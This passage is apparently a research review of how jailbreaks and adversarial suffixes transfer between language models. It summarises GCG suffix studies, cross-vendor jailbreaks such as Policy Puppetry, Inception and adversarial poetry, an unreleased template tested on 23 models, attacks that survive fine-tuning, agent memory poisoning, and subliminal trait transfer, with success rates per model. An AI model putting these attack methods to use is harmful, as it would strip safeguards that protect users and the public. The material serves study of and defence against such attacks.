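Two 2025 studies tried to say in advance which attacks will transfer. The one by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looks at what a string does inside a model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in these activations. To compute it, researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for many harmless ones:

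v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless)

Adding v to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, and removing v makes the model more willing to answer harmful ones. Ball and colleagues therefore measured how far a string pushes a request away from refusal. If a(x) is the activation for request x alone and a(x, s) the activation once the string follows it, then

push = a(x)·v − a(x, s)·v

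They also measured how strongly each request pointed towards refusal to begin with, and how far the string moved the activations in other directions.

The team ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, which produced 10,000 strings per model. They then paired each string with the 99 requests it was not built for, giving 990,000 pairs per model, and fitted a statistical model of which pairs succeed.

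Push was the best predictor on three of the four models. With the other measurements at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B, 37 on Llama-2-7B and 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna-13B it multiplied them by about 32, but the request's closeness to refusal mattered even more, with one standard deviation closer dividing the odds by more than 100. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, raising the odds on two models and lowering them on the other two. A string was also slightly more likely to work on requests similar in meaning to its original one, but this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation on any model.

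Almost all of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed only Qwen and Llama-3.2, with 9,900 pairs in each direction. Strings built on Llama-3.2, the harder of the two to break, worked on Qwen much more often than Qwen's strings worked on Llama-3.2. From Llama-3.2 to Qwen, an extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 4. From Qwen to Llama-3.2, successes were too rare to show any pattern. The evidence that push predicts transfer between models therefore comes from one pair of models, in one direction.

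Ball and colleagues tested whether push causes success by changing GCG's loss to reward push. On Llama-3.2, the best of six settings raised the share of string-request pairs that succeeded from 1.4% to 2.1%, while two others lowered it to about 1%. Push therefore seems to cause some of the success, but optimising for it too hard produces worse strings.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. (Another version of the paper is titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.) They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They measured a prompt's strength on a model by the average harm score of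 the model's ten replies, and counted the prompt as a success on another model if the most harmful of that model's ten replies scored above 0.5 out of 1.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary, harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the nearest activations in each model. The similarity score is the number of prompts that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the two lists typically share 50 prompts, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

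Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, no similar pair had poor transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also transferred well, though similarity and transfer were much more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Transfer here is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the second model had a higher strength on the first than a prompt that fails on the second. A value of 0.5 means that an attacker can't use strength on the first model to predict success on the second. A high value means that he can tell which of his jailbreaks are more likely to work on the second model, though most of them may still fail there.

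This may explain why Meade and colleagues saw no transfer between the two Llama-2 models, even though the models are presumably quite similar. Their strings hardly worked on the models they were built on, and a jailbreak that is weak on its original model is unlikely to work on another.

Angell and colleagues then ran a version of the test that Zou's team had proposed. They trained a "student" model from one family to imitate a "teacher" from another, using the teacher's replies to 52,000 requests, all of them harmless. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it would keep its ability to refuse. When Qwen-2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. The score rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs.

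For all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more effective on the teacher. GCG strings built on the trained student also transferred better than strings built on the original. This is good evidence that Zou's team was right about copies. It also fits with what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found, that it took fewer strings to break a pool of models after they had all learned from DeepSeek-R1. An attacker could copy a closed model in the same way by asking it only harmless questions, so the provider would have little reason to notice. However, Angell and colleagues tested only open teachers, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. They conclude that developers should put more effort into filters outside the model, because an attacker's copy cannot reproduce a filter that isn't in the weights.

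### Attacks from small open models on newer systems

The summary of CyberScoop's September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, mentions "jailbreaks found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson runs the security company Gray Swan AI and co-wrote the GCG paper. The summary doesn't cite a study, and he may have been describing the 2023 result. Results on transfer from other 2026 research are mixed.

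GCG strings transfer less well to newer models. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), they succeeded in 31% of tests on GPT-4.1 and none on GPT-5. The paper's own method, which aims for a reply with a certain meaning rather than GCG's fixed wording, succeeded in 47% of tests on GPT-4.1 and 19% on GPT-5. The researchers often saw GPT-5 begin a harmful reply before a separate filter replaced it with a refusal, so the model itself may be easier to attack than these figures suggest.

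Prompt injections transfer far better to models in the same family than to unrelated models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports on GCG strings built on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to make agents follow planted instructions. For cases in which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B, the researchers tried the same strings on seven other models. The strings worked between 22% and 36% of the time on other Qwen models, including one with nearly 60 times as many parameters, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings built for a single task worked 1.9% of the time, and universal ones 7.7%.

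These numbers are encouraging for a company that runs half its agents on Qwen and half on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A string built on a small Qwen model might compromise a quarter of the Qwen agents and almost none of the Claude agents. The numbers are less encouraging for a company that mixes a small Qwen model with a large one and considers that diverse.

*SlotGCG* (2026) reports much better transfer. Its method chooses where in the request to insert its tokens, while GCG puts them all at the end. The paper reports that universal strings built on Vicuna-7B alone transferred strongly to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when tested on the same 388 requests that Zou's team used. If this result holds up, Gemini resisted the Qwen strings more because of how they were built than because it lacked shared weaknesses.

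An attacker can also generate many strings instead of searching for one. *SALSA* collected GCG-style strings from Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 and trained a model to write similar ones. With 100 of these strings per request, at least one worked on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper presents this as evidence that such strings exploit a structure that different models share. That may be right, but 100 independent tries would reach 99% even if each string had only a 4.5% chance of working. GPT-3.5 is also a very old target.

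*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a program that evolves fake conversations leading up to a harmful request. Attacks found on one open model worked on only some of the others, and when one model's attacks worked on a second, the second's attacks did not always work on the first. Ball and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry with Llama-3.2 and Qwen. The paper recommends building attacks on larger open models, whose jailbreaks seemed to transfer more widely.

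Even between two models from one developer, transfer can depend on the software around them. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory to take effect in a later conversation. The researchers tuned their attacks on GPT-5-mini and reused them unchanged on GPT-5. The success rate on test cases fell from 80% to 70% with a memory system that searches stored text for relevant passages, from 60% to 35% when the agent kept its history in the model's context, and from 85% to zero with a memory product called Mem0. The researchers think Mem0 requires more precisely formatted injections, which an attacker would have to tune again for GPT-5.

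## Which public jailbreaks have worked across many companies' models?

Attackers can sometimes find an exploit that works on several companies' models without using a search program. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, so anyone can paste the same text into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compare the replies. People have announced several of these as "universal", or as working on "all major models". Such claims could mean that the jailbreak worked at least once on every model, or that it works on almost every request to every model, which would be far more alarming.

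### DAN, Crescendo and Skeleton Key

The first famous jailbreak was "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", which ChatGPT users began sharing in late 2022. The user tells the model to play a character that has no rules. The security company Palo Alto Networks later tested a range of AI products and found that DAN had become less effective, but that every product was still vulnerable to some jailbreak. Asking for a story worked particularly well.

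In 2024 Microsoft researchers described two more jailbreaks. One, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, building on the model's own replies. It worked on models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. But the attacker has to adapt each message to the last reply, so Crescendo isn't a fixed text that someone could send to 10,000 agents.

Skeleton Key is closer to a fixed text. It gets the model to answer every request, adding a warning to dangerous answers instead of refusing. Microsoft tried it on seven models from six companies, with requests on subjects such as explosives and bioweapons, and reported that all seven complied, but gave no success rates. Before publishing the attack, Microsoft told the other companies about it and added a defence to its own cloud service.

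*Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?*, an article from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a stricter test from the same period. EPFL researchers wrote a prompt template for each model and used it for 50 harmful requests. They succeeded on all 50 with more than a dozen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. But different models were vulnerable to different templates, so this was not a single jailbreak that worked on all of them.

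### Policy Puppetry and Inception

In April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer announced a single jailbreak for models from eight companies. Its method, Policy Puppetry, makes a request look like a configuration file, so the model treats the attacker's text as a policy to follow. The strongest version also uses role-play and disguised spelling.

*Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 models and marks a single prompt template as effective against all of them. It doesn't report how many requests the team tried, how many times they tried each one or how many worked. The entries for o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro add "with minor adjustments", which means that the team reworded the harmful request, so an identical prompt worked on at most 18 of the models.

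The team also attacked a deployed healthcare chatbot whose system prompt told it to answer every request for medical advice with a fixed refusal. They got it to produce a treatment plan by using a version of the attack written for its instructions. McCauley and colleagues write that they have tested such attacks on many other agents and specialised chatbots, but they give no results for those tests.

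HiddenLayer's researchers argue that Policy Puppetry is hard to patch because it exploits how many models learn from text about policies. They do not report any fixes by the eight companies. They recommend HiddenLayer's own monitoring product, so the company had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as one that model developers can't solve by themselves.

The next day, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, described two more cross-company jailbreaks in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The first, Inception, asks the model to imagine one fictional scenario inside another. CERT/CC reported that it affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second asks the model how it should not reply to a request, and affected all of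 these except Meta AI. Both worked with almost the same wording across the affected services. CERT/CC considered them low in severity on their own, but thought that their reach across so many services made abuse more likely. It published no success rates either.

It is unclear what the companies did about these two jailbreaks. CERT/CC writes that various vendors sent statements and changed their services to prevent the attacks. But its list of seven vendors includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called Inception a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the model's architecture. The list also marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, which contradicts CERT/CC's main text.

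At least one of the fixes may not have lasted. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a security researcher who told Anthropic about Inception and heard that the company considered it resolved. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, he retried the same prompts and found Claude still vulnerable. This is a second-hand account of one person's test, but Inception wouldn't be the only jailbreak to keep working after it was published. Futurism reported on a Ben-Gurion University study in which a technique discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many of the leading chatbots.

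### Poems and folktales

In late 2025, the Italian researchers Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak worked across different companies' models. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, they rewrote harmful requests as verse. If asking for the murderer's name in a detective novel were forbidden, for example, the poem might describe a country house at dusk and end by asking which guest has blood on his cuffs.

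The team wrote 20 such poems, in English and Italian, about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI systems escaping human control. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, with the providers' default safety settings. Three open-weight models then classified each reply as safe or unsafe by majority vote. People labelled 600 of the replies to check these classifications.

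On average, 62% of the 20 poems worked on a given model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to all 20, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to two each, and GPT-5-nano to none. The success rates of individual poems are a better measure of how far a single exploit can reach. The two best poems each worked on 21 of the 25 models, and the worst worked on six. No poem worked on all 25, so "universal" in the paper's title describes the poetic style, not any one prompt.

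A larger test in the same paper is more convincing because it has a control. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark as verse, and sent the models both the plain and the poetic versions.

| Company | Unsafe replies to plain requests | Unsafe replies to the same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
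| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Requests written in verse clearly weakened the safeguards of most companies' models. They had little effect on Anthropic's models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose.

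A company's smaller models often resisted the poems better than its larger ones. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out what a poem is asking for. If so, GPT-5-nano's perfect score is partly due to poor comprehension, and a more capable model with the same safety training could do worse.

For their next attack, described in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk tales, each with a harmful procedure hidden in its plot. They asked the models to analyse each tale using the scheme of Vladimir Propp, a Russian folklorist who divided folktales into standard plot functions. The model then describes the procedure as part of its literary analysis.

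The tales worked 71.3% of the time on the 25 earlier models and Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates ranged from 33% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% on Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5, which had resisted 18 of the 20 poems, gave unsafe replies to 43% of the tales.

These rates may overstate how well the attack works in general. Some captions in the paper indicate that the 71.3% covers only the ten most successful prompts, while another refers to all 40 tales. Each tale also contained the beginnings of a harmful procedure, so some of the harmful material in a reply may have come from the attacker.

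Bisconti and colleagues call both attacks universal because they achieve "non-trivial" success rates on every model family without adaptation. By that definition, an attack can be universal even if it usually fails on some of the models. They also argue that developers can't block such attacks by filtering for particular patterns, because there are too many literary forms to list. That seems right, but the low success rates for verse on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggest that safeguards need not recognise each form separately.

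The security company F5 added the tales to its monthly tests in July 2026. F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gives 55 models a security score based on a suite of attacks, so it can't show how well the tales alone worked. Among the latest flagship models, scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3, although the flagships were fairly close in capability. Scores for open-weight models also varied widely. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 84, ahead of the flagships from OpenAI and Google, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 47.

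### One template on 23 models

The most detailed public test of a single prompt against multiple companies' models came from AI safety research. In August 2025, an independent researcher was building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly act against their users' wishes. To produce training examples for them, the researcher wrote a prompt that got models to invent transcripts of misbehaving agents.

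On 9 September the researcher began to wonder if a criminal could use the same prompt. The researcher spent two or three hours turning it into a template with a slot for any harmful request and getting the template to work reliably on one model. About three days later, the researcher had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models. The template combines ideas that others had already published, including a claim of authority, a fictional setting, an assumed character and a rigid output format. The researcher has not released it.

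The main test, published in 2026, used 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researcher put each request into the template and sent it to 23 models from seven companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its help was, and only a 1 counted as a success. Where possible, the researcher tested each model with reasoning set to high and again with it off or as low as the service allowed.

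The table shows the share of the 179 requests that succeeded on 15 of the models.

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | No reasoning mode |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
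| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

The prompt succeeded between 84% and 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, including three that are not in the table. These rates are very high for a single prompt that nobody had tuned to any of the models, especially under such a strict definition of success. A biologist who reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok found technical gaps and errors, but also extensive, usable detail on dangerous subjects.

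The template worked on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on none to the three newer Claude models. Anthropic had improved its safety training in the meantime and put filters around some models. The test can't fully separate the effects of the training and the filters. Anthropic's service returned empty replies to about half the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, probably because a filter had stopped them. It returned no empty replies from Haiku 4.5, so Haiku's resistance may come mostly from its training.

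Meta's two models differ almost as much. The researcher tested Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, without any outside filter. Muse Spark 1.1 is available only through Meta's service, which blocked 114 of the 179 requests at the lowest reasoning setting and all 179 at the high setting. The one apparent success on Muse Spark was probably a scoring error. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how well Maverick would have done behind the same filter.

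SpaceXAI's filter blocked between 30% and 41% of the harmful requests when the researcher sent them in plain form, but none when they were inside the template. The Grok models themselves still refused most of the requests in the template. Grok 4 had been one of the easiest models to break in autumn 2025, but in the later test the template worked on only 11% of requests. SpaceXAI may have strengthened the model's safeguards after release, though the company has not confirmed this.

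Reasoning made a large difference to some models. In at least 86% of its replies with reasoning on, Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt before answering. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash mostly used the extra reasoning to work out a more detailed harmful answer. Similarly, reasoning made Qwen models easier to jailbreak in earlier tests. A company that turns reasoning on for safety would have to test its effect on the model it uses.

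To test why the template worked, the researcher also removed one of its six components at a time and sent the requests again with reasoning off. Removing the component that mattered most overall cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 100% to about 2%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with 47% of requests. A second component was vital on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and another mattered mainly on Gemini 3 Pro. The sixth component made no real difference on any model.

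So the template may work on many models partly because it contains several exploits, and different models are vulnerable to different ones. If so, one company could easily block the template without learning anything that helps another. Timm and colleagues' leaderboard also includes universal jailbreaks built by combining known techniques. One weakness of the removal tests is that taking out a component also shortens the prompt, and the researcher could not completely separate the two effects.

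The researcher also changed the template so that a model would answer harmless questions with advice meant to hurt the person asking. This worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro over several exchanges. To use it against other people, an attacker would need to get between them and the model, for instance by running one of the unofficial resellers described earlier. The attacker could then harm every customer of that reseller.

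The researcher told every affected company that would accept a report about the problem. Some fixed it, while others later released new models that had it.

### One success per model, or reliable success?

The published results give a rough count of how many models each jailbreak broke, though the standards for counting a model as broken differ. For the template, the table uses whichever reasoning setting gave the higher success rate.

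| Jailbreak | Models or services tested | Worked at least once | Worked on more than half of prompts | Worked on more than three-quarters of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Puppetry | 21 | 21 | Not published | Not published |
| Inception | At least 8 | 8 | Not published | Not published |
| 20 handwritten poems | 25 | 24 | 16 | 9 |
| Cyberpunk tales | 26 | 26 | 20 | 15 |
| The 2025 template | 23 | 20 | 11 | 9 |

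For Policy Puppetry and Inception, "all major models" meant that the attack succeeded at least once, or an unspecified number of times, on each model. Both may have worked far more reliably, but outsiders can't tell from what the two groups published. If one success is enough, the poems broke 24 of 25 models, including GPT-5, which resisted 90% of them. The count also allows a different poem for each model, but an attacker sending one message to a mixed fleet would have to choose a single poem in advance.

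The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers defined a harmful reply differently. A reply to the poems could count as unsafe if it merely went along with a harmful request, while a reply to the template had to get a perfect score for detailed help. The scoring method can greatly change the measured success rate. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) scored one set of attacks on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini in two ways. A yes-or-no count gave a success rate of 22.6%, and a weighted score, which also gives credit for replies that the yes-or-no count treats as failures, gave 52.7%.

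In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced a jailbreak for all models but withheld it. Pliny gave no evidence that others could check, so the table leaves it out. A new jailbreak is plausible because Pliny has found real ones before, including one for GPT-5.2 that used the same idea of inventing training data as the 2025 template. But that record is little evidence that the new jailbreak works on every model, let alone reliably. Success can vary widely between models. The 2025 template, for example, worked on all 179 requests to one Claude model and on none to three others.

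Someone who only wants a forbidden answer can usually pick a model that is easy to jailbreak, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A jailbreak that works across many companies' models matters more to an attacker whose targets have already chosen which models to use.

The protection a company gets from using several vendors depends on which vendors it chooses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to 100% of the poems and 86% of the tales, and the template worked on at least 96% of requests. The figures were 95%, 70% and 98% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 70%, 88% and 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. A company that divided its agents among these three models would have had very little protection from any of the attacks. If it had replaced one of them with Claude Haiku 4.5, most attempts on the agents using that model would have failed, since its figures were 10%, 33% and 0%.

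## Do models fine-tuned from the same base share its weaknesses?

Suppose the furniture shop and the bank download the same open-weight model, fine-tune it on their own support chats and keep the results on private servers. An attacker can't inspect either fine-tuned model, and the bank may ban him after a few suspicious messages. But he can download the base model and search it for weaknesses for months without anyone noticing. If those weaknesses survive fine-tuning, his exploit will be ready before he sends either company a message.

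An attacker needs to know which base model the companies used. Many companies advertise it, and *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites research that identified a model's base from its replies with over 90% accuracy.

### How many models descend from the same bases

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists nearly 3 million of them. In summer 2026 it counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, about 5% of the total, according to Constellation Research. That count was growing by about 200 a day. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, and Meta's had about 58,000, including about 32,000 from Llama.

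These counts include compressed copies and leave out private fine-tunes, which matter more here. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, and finds them concentrated on models from Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. Qwen models come in many sizes and generations, so their derivatives don't all share one base model. The prompt injection strings described earlier usually failed to transfer even from one Qwen model to another.

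### Attacks built on the public base

Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker has the base model's weights but can't send the fine-tuned model any messages before the attack. They took eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests that were stated plainly, so the extra training had not simply removed their safeguards.

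The researchers then looked inside each base for signs that a jailbreak would survive fine-tuning:

1. Run GCG, the search method described earlier, on the base to build adversarial strings for 400 harmful requests.
2. Try the resulting prompts on several practice fine-tunes of the same base, and record which prompts still work.
3. Record the base's activations as it reads each prompt. At each layer, fit a linear classifier that separates the prompts that survived from the rest.

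For Llama-2-7B, classifiers from about the 15th layer onwards were right about 75% of the time or more on a fine-tune they had not been trained on, even when that fine-tune was the mathematical one and none of the training fine-tunes were.

Each classifier gives a direction in the activations that points towards survival. Let h(r) be the base's activation for a plain request r, and h(x) its activation once the attacker has added a string to it. Let u be the direction linked to breaking the base, and v the average of the directions linked to surviving fine-tuning. The attack looks for a string with a high score on

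[h(x) − h(r)]·u + λ[h(x) − h(r)]·v

averaged over the chosen layers, where λ sets the weight on survival. A program keeps the best strings, makes random edits to the others and repeats.

The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests for which a prompt worked on both the model used to build it and the fine-tune, averaged over five fine-tunes of each base model.

| Base of the fine-tunes | GCG, built on the true base | GCG, built on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | New attack, built on the true base |
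|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

GCG clearly worked better when built on the target's true base model, succeeding on an average of 22% of requests, compared with 9% when built on the other two models. These averages leave out the Llama-2-7B row because this version of Vicuna is itself a fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, so both source models were closely related to the targets in that row.

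The new attack depended less on using the target's true base. Tan and colleagues also built its prompts on each base and tried them on fine-tunes of the others. Prompts built on the true base usually worked best, but many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%. Prompts built on Qwen-7B worked better on a DeepSeek fine-tune than on Qwen-7B's own. Prompts built on Llama-2-13B did much worse, with an average success rate of about 37% on fine-tunes of other bases. A company that hides which base it used may therefore gain little protection against a strong attack.

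The new attack seems to owe much of its success to its strength on the base model, where it succeeded on 82% to 100% of requests, compared with 24% to 72% for GCG. In one test on a Llama-2-7B fine-tune, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the success rate only from 56% to 66%. These results fit Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better.

It is also unclear what the classifiers learned. When the researchers switched to another kind of linear classifier that was nearly as accurate, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 44%. If the base model had a single, well-defined feature for surviving fine-tuning, the two classifiers should have learned roughly the same direction.

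The table doesn't show how many fine-tunes a single prompt would break, because the researchers built a separate prompt for each request and new prompts for each target, using the other four fine-tunes for practice. The automated judge also counted some weak answers as successes. When two people checked 50 of the answers it had counted as successes, they found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete help in the other 13.

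### How much further training stops an inherited attack?

Dividing each success rate by the attack's success rate on the base gives a rough estimate of what share of working prompts still work after fine-tuning. The estimate is 36% to 56% for GCG, depending on the base, and 67% to 89% for the new attack.

The fine-tuning was fairly light. Each model went once through a dataset of 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for one Llama-2-7B fine-tune, and the new attack worked about as well each time. A further round of preference training lowered the attack's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, and adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered it by 3 to 20 points.

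The researchers never reached the point where inherited attacks fail, and they did not try much heavier training. The amount of training needed probably depends on the attack, since one extra training stage was enough to stop Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images from transferring.

None of the six existing defences tested brought the new attack's success rate below 47% on any base model. However, none was a content filter like those that did well in Xin and colleagues' tests.

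Tan and colleagues propose a defence in which a company, before fine-tuning, secretly reorders the units inside the base model's layers and rescales some of the weights without changing the model's outputs. On models fine-tuned from these altered bases, the attack worked on only 16% to 34% of requests. The reason isn't obvious, because the altered base computes the same outputs as the original, so the attacker's prompts must break it just as often. Any protection must come from the altered base changing differently during fine-tuning, and the study doesn't show that this happens.

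### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

Cisco went beyond light fine-tuning when it built Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model. It continued Llama-3.1-8B's pretraining on security texts, then trained the model to follow instructions. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared how Foundation-Sec-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged whether scripts in PowerShell, a Microsoft language for administering computers, were malicious.

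Fetterman looked for the parts of each model that produce the verdict. He paired 293 malicious scripts with harmless ones that contained the same suspicious commands, then swapped activations within each pair to see which swaps changed the verdict. In both models, the same component in the first layer detected suspicious commands, and attention heads in layer 12 carried most of the evidence forward. In Foundation-Sec, swapping the activations of four of these heads removed about 81% of the model's average leaning towards "malicious" and changed its verdict on 87 of the 293 pairs.

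Fine-tuning had changed how much each head mattered. Foundation-Sec relied on fewer heads than Llama and had learned to associate particular spellings of commands with malicious scripts. It scored 100% on 74 ordinary pairs, compared with 95.3% for Llama. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, Foundation-Sec wrongly passed 19 of 153 as harmless, while Llama passed none. Replacing one download command with its standard abbreviation fooled Foundation-Sec all four times. The heads still carried the evidence of malice in these cases, but later processing reversed its effect.

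An attacker who studied only Llama would have missed these weaknesses. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a company's model with some of its base's weaknesses and some new ones, which other models built from that base may not share.

The comparison covers only one pair of models on one task, and most of the misses came from groups of only four scripts. Four misses out of four are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 40%. Neither model was fine-tuned from the other. Meta gave its version separate instruction training, so some of the differences may come from Meta's training rather than Cisco's. Finding the same internal pathway in both models also doesn't show that an exploit transfers. Llama made no mistakes on the rewritten scripts, so there was no weakness for Foundation-Sec to share.

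### Subliminal learning

Related models can also affect one another through training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, while a control student trained on numbers from a model without the instruction did not.

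The trait passed between copies of the same model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs on any prompt then change by about Jd, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. A student that takes a small training step towards those outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

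d·(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. So if the student moves at all, it moves partly in the teacher's direction, even when the prompts are only about numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not on every model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker version in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In the most striking case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control. But some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

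The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the system prompt and on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. One student named the wolf in 50% of replies under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions to both the LoRA result and the need for a shared base. Traits passed when all of a small model's weights were trained, and also between models with different starting weights. A shared base still mattered a great deal with number lists. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student's preference rose above that of every control in 97% of runs, and the typical rise in those runs was 35 percentage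 points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. The shared base mattered less when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. In that set-up, the trait passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

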